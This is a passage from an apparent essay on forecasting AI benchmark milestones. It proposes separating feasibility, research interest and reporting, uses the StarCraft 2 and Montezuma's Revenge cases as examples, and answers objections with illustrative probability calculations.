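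When a question about an achievement resolves without the achievement happening, the result may not show why. Metaculus' *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* resolved as "after 30 November 2023", the latest date it allowed. The task may have been too hard, or no laboratory may have cared enough to finish it. The wording also has to specify what kind of match counts, because AlphaStar won some informal show matches against Serral, the 2018 world champion.

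The question should specify the computing budget, whether the relevant date is that of the result or its announcement, and whether the best run or the average counts. In 2016, one run of an Atari agent passed Brundage's 120% threshold for "superhuman" play in Montezuma's Revenge, but the result was not reproducible. His forecast for 2017 hadn't specified which kind of result would count, and he later marked it as wrong.

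### Objections

Feasibility and interest are not independent. Researchers choose tasks that look feasible, and their work can also make a task feasible, as when DeepMind and Blizzard released tools for StarCraft II. But a correlation between the two need not change the forecast much. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance each to attempt rates of 20% and 80%. With the original feasibility dates, the chance of a solution by the end of year 3 is 46%.

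Now suppose the high attempt rate goes with an easier game, which has an 80% chance of being feasible by the end of year 1 and a 90% chance by the end of year 2. The low rate goes with a harder game, with chances of 20% and 60%. The average feasibility is the same as before, but the chance of a solution rises to 50%. This change is much smaller than the rise from 23% to 47% when interest responds to progress, so modeling that response matters more than modeling the initial correlation.

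A more serious objection is that the attempt rate is a guess. If a forecaster can only narrow it to between 10% and 40% a year, the chance of solving the example game by the end of year 3 lies between 12% and 42%. A single trend line looks more precise only because the same guess is implicit. When a three-part forecast fails, the forecaster can at least check whether the mistake was about difficulty, interest or reporting.

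Feasibility also depends on budget. A task may become feasible for a large laboratory in 2027 and for a student in 2030, and the two may have very different chances of trying it. A careful forecast would give each group its own feasibility dates and attempt rate, but this adds more inputs that nobody has measured.

Nobody has shown that three-part forecasts are more accurate than simple extrapolation. Brundage's trend-based forecasts did better than those based on his impressions of a field, so a poor estimate of interest could make a good trend forecast worse. For a popular benchmark with many recent results, a forecaster can reasonably start with the trend and adjust it only if effort is clearly about to change. The three-part method should help most with neglected benchmarks.
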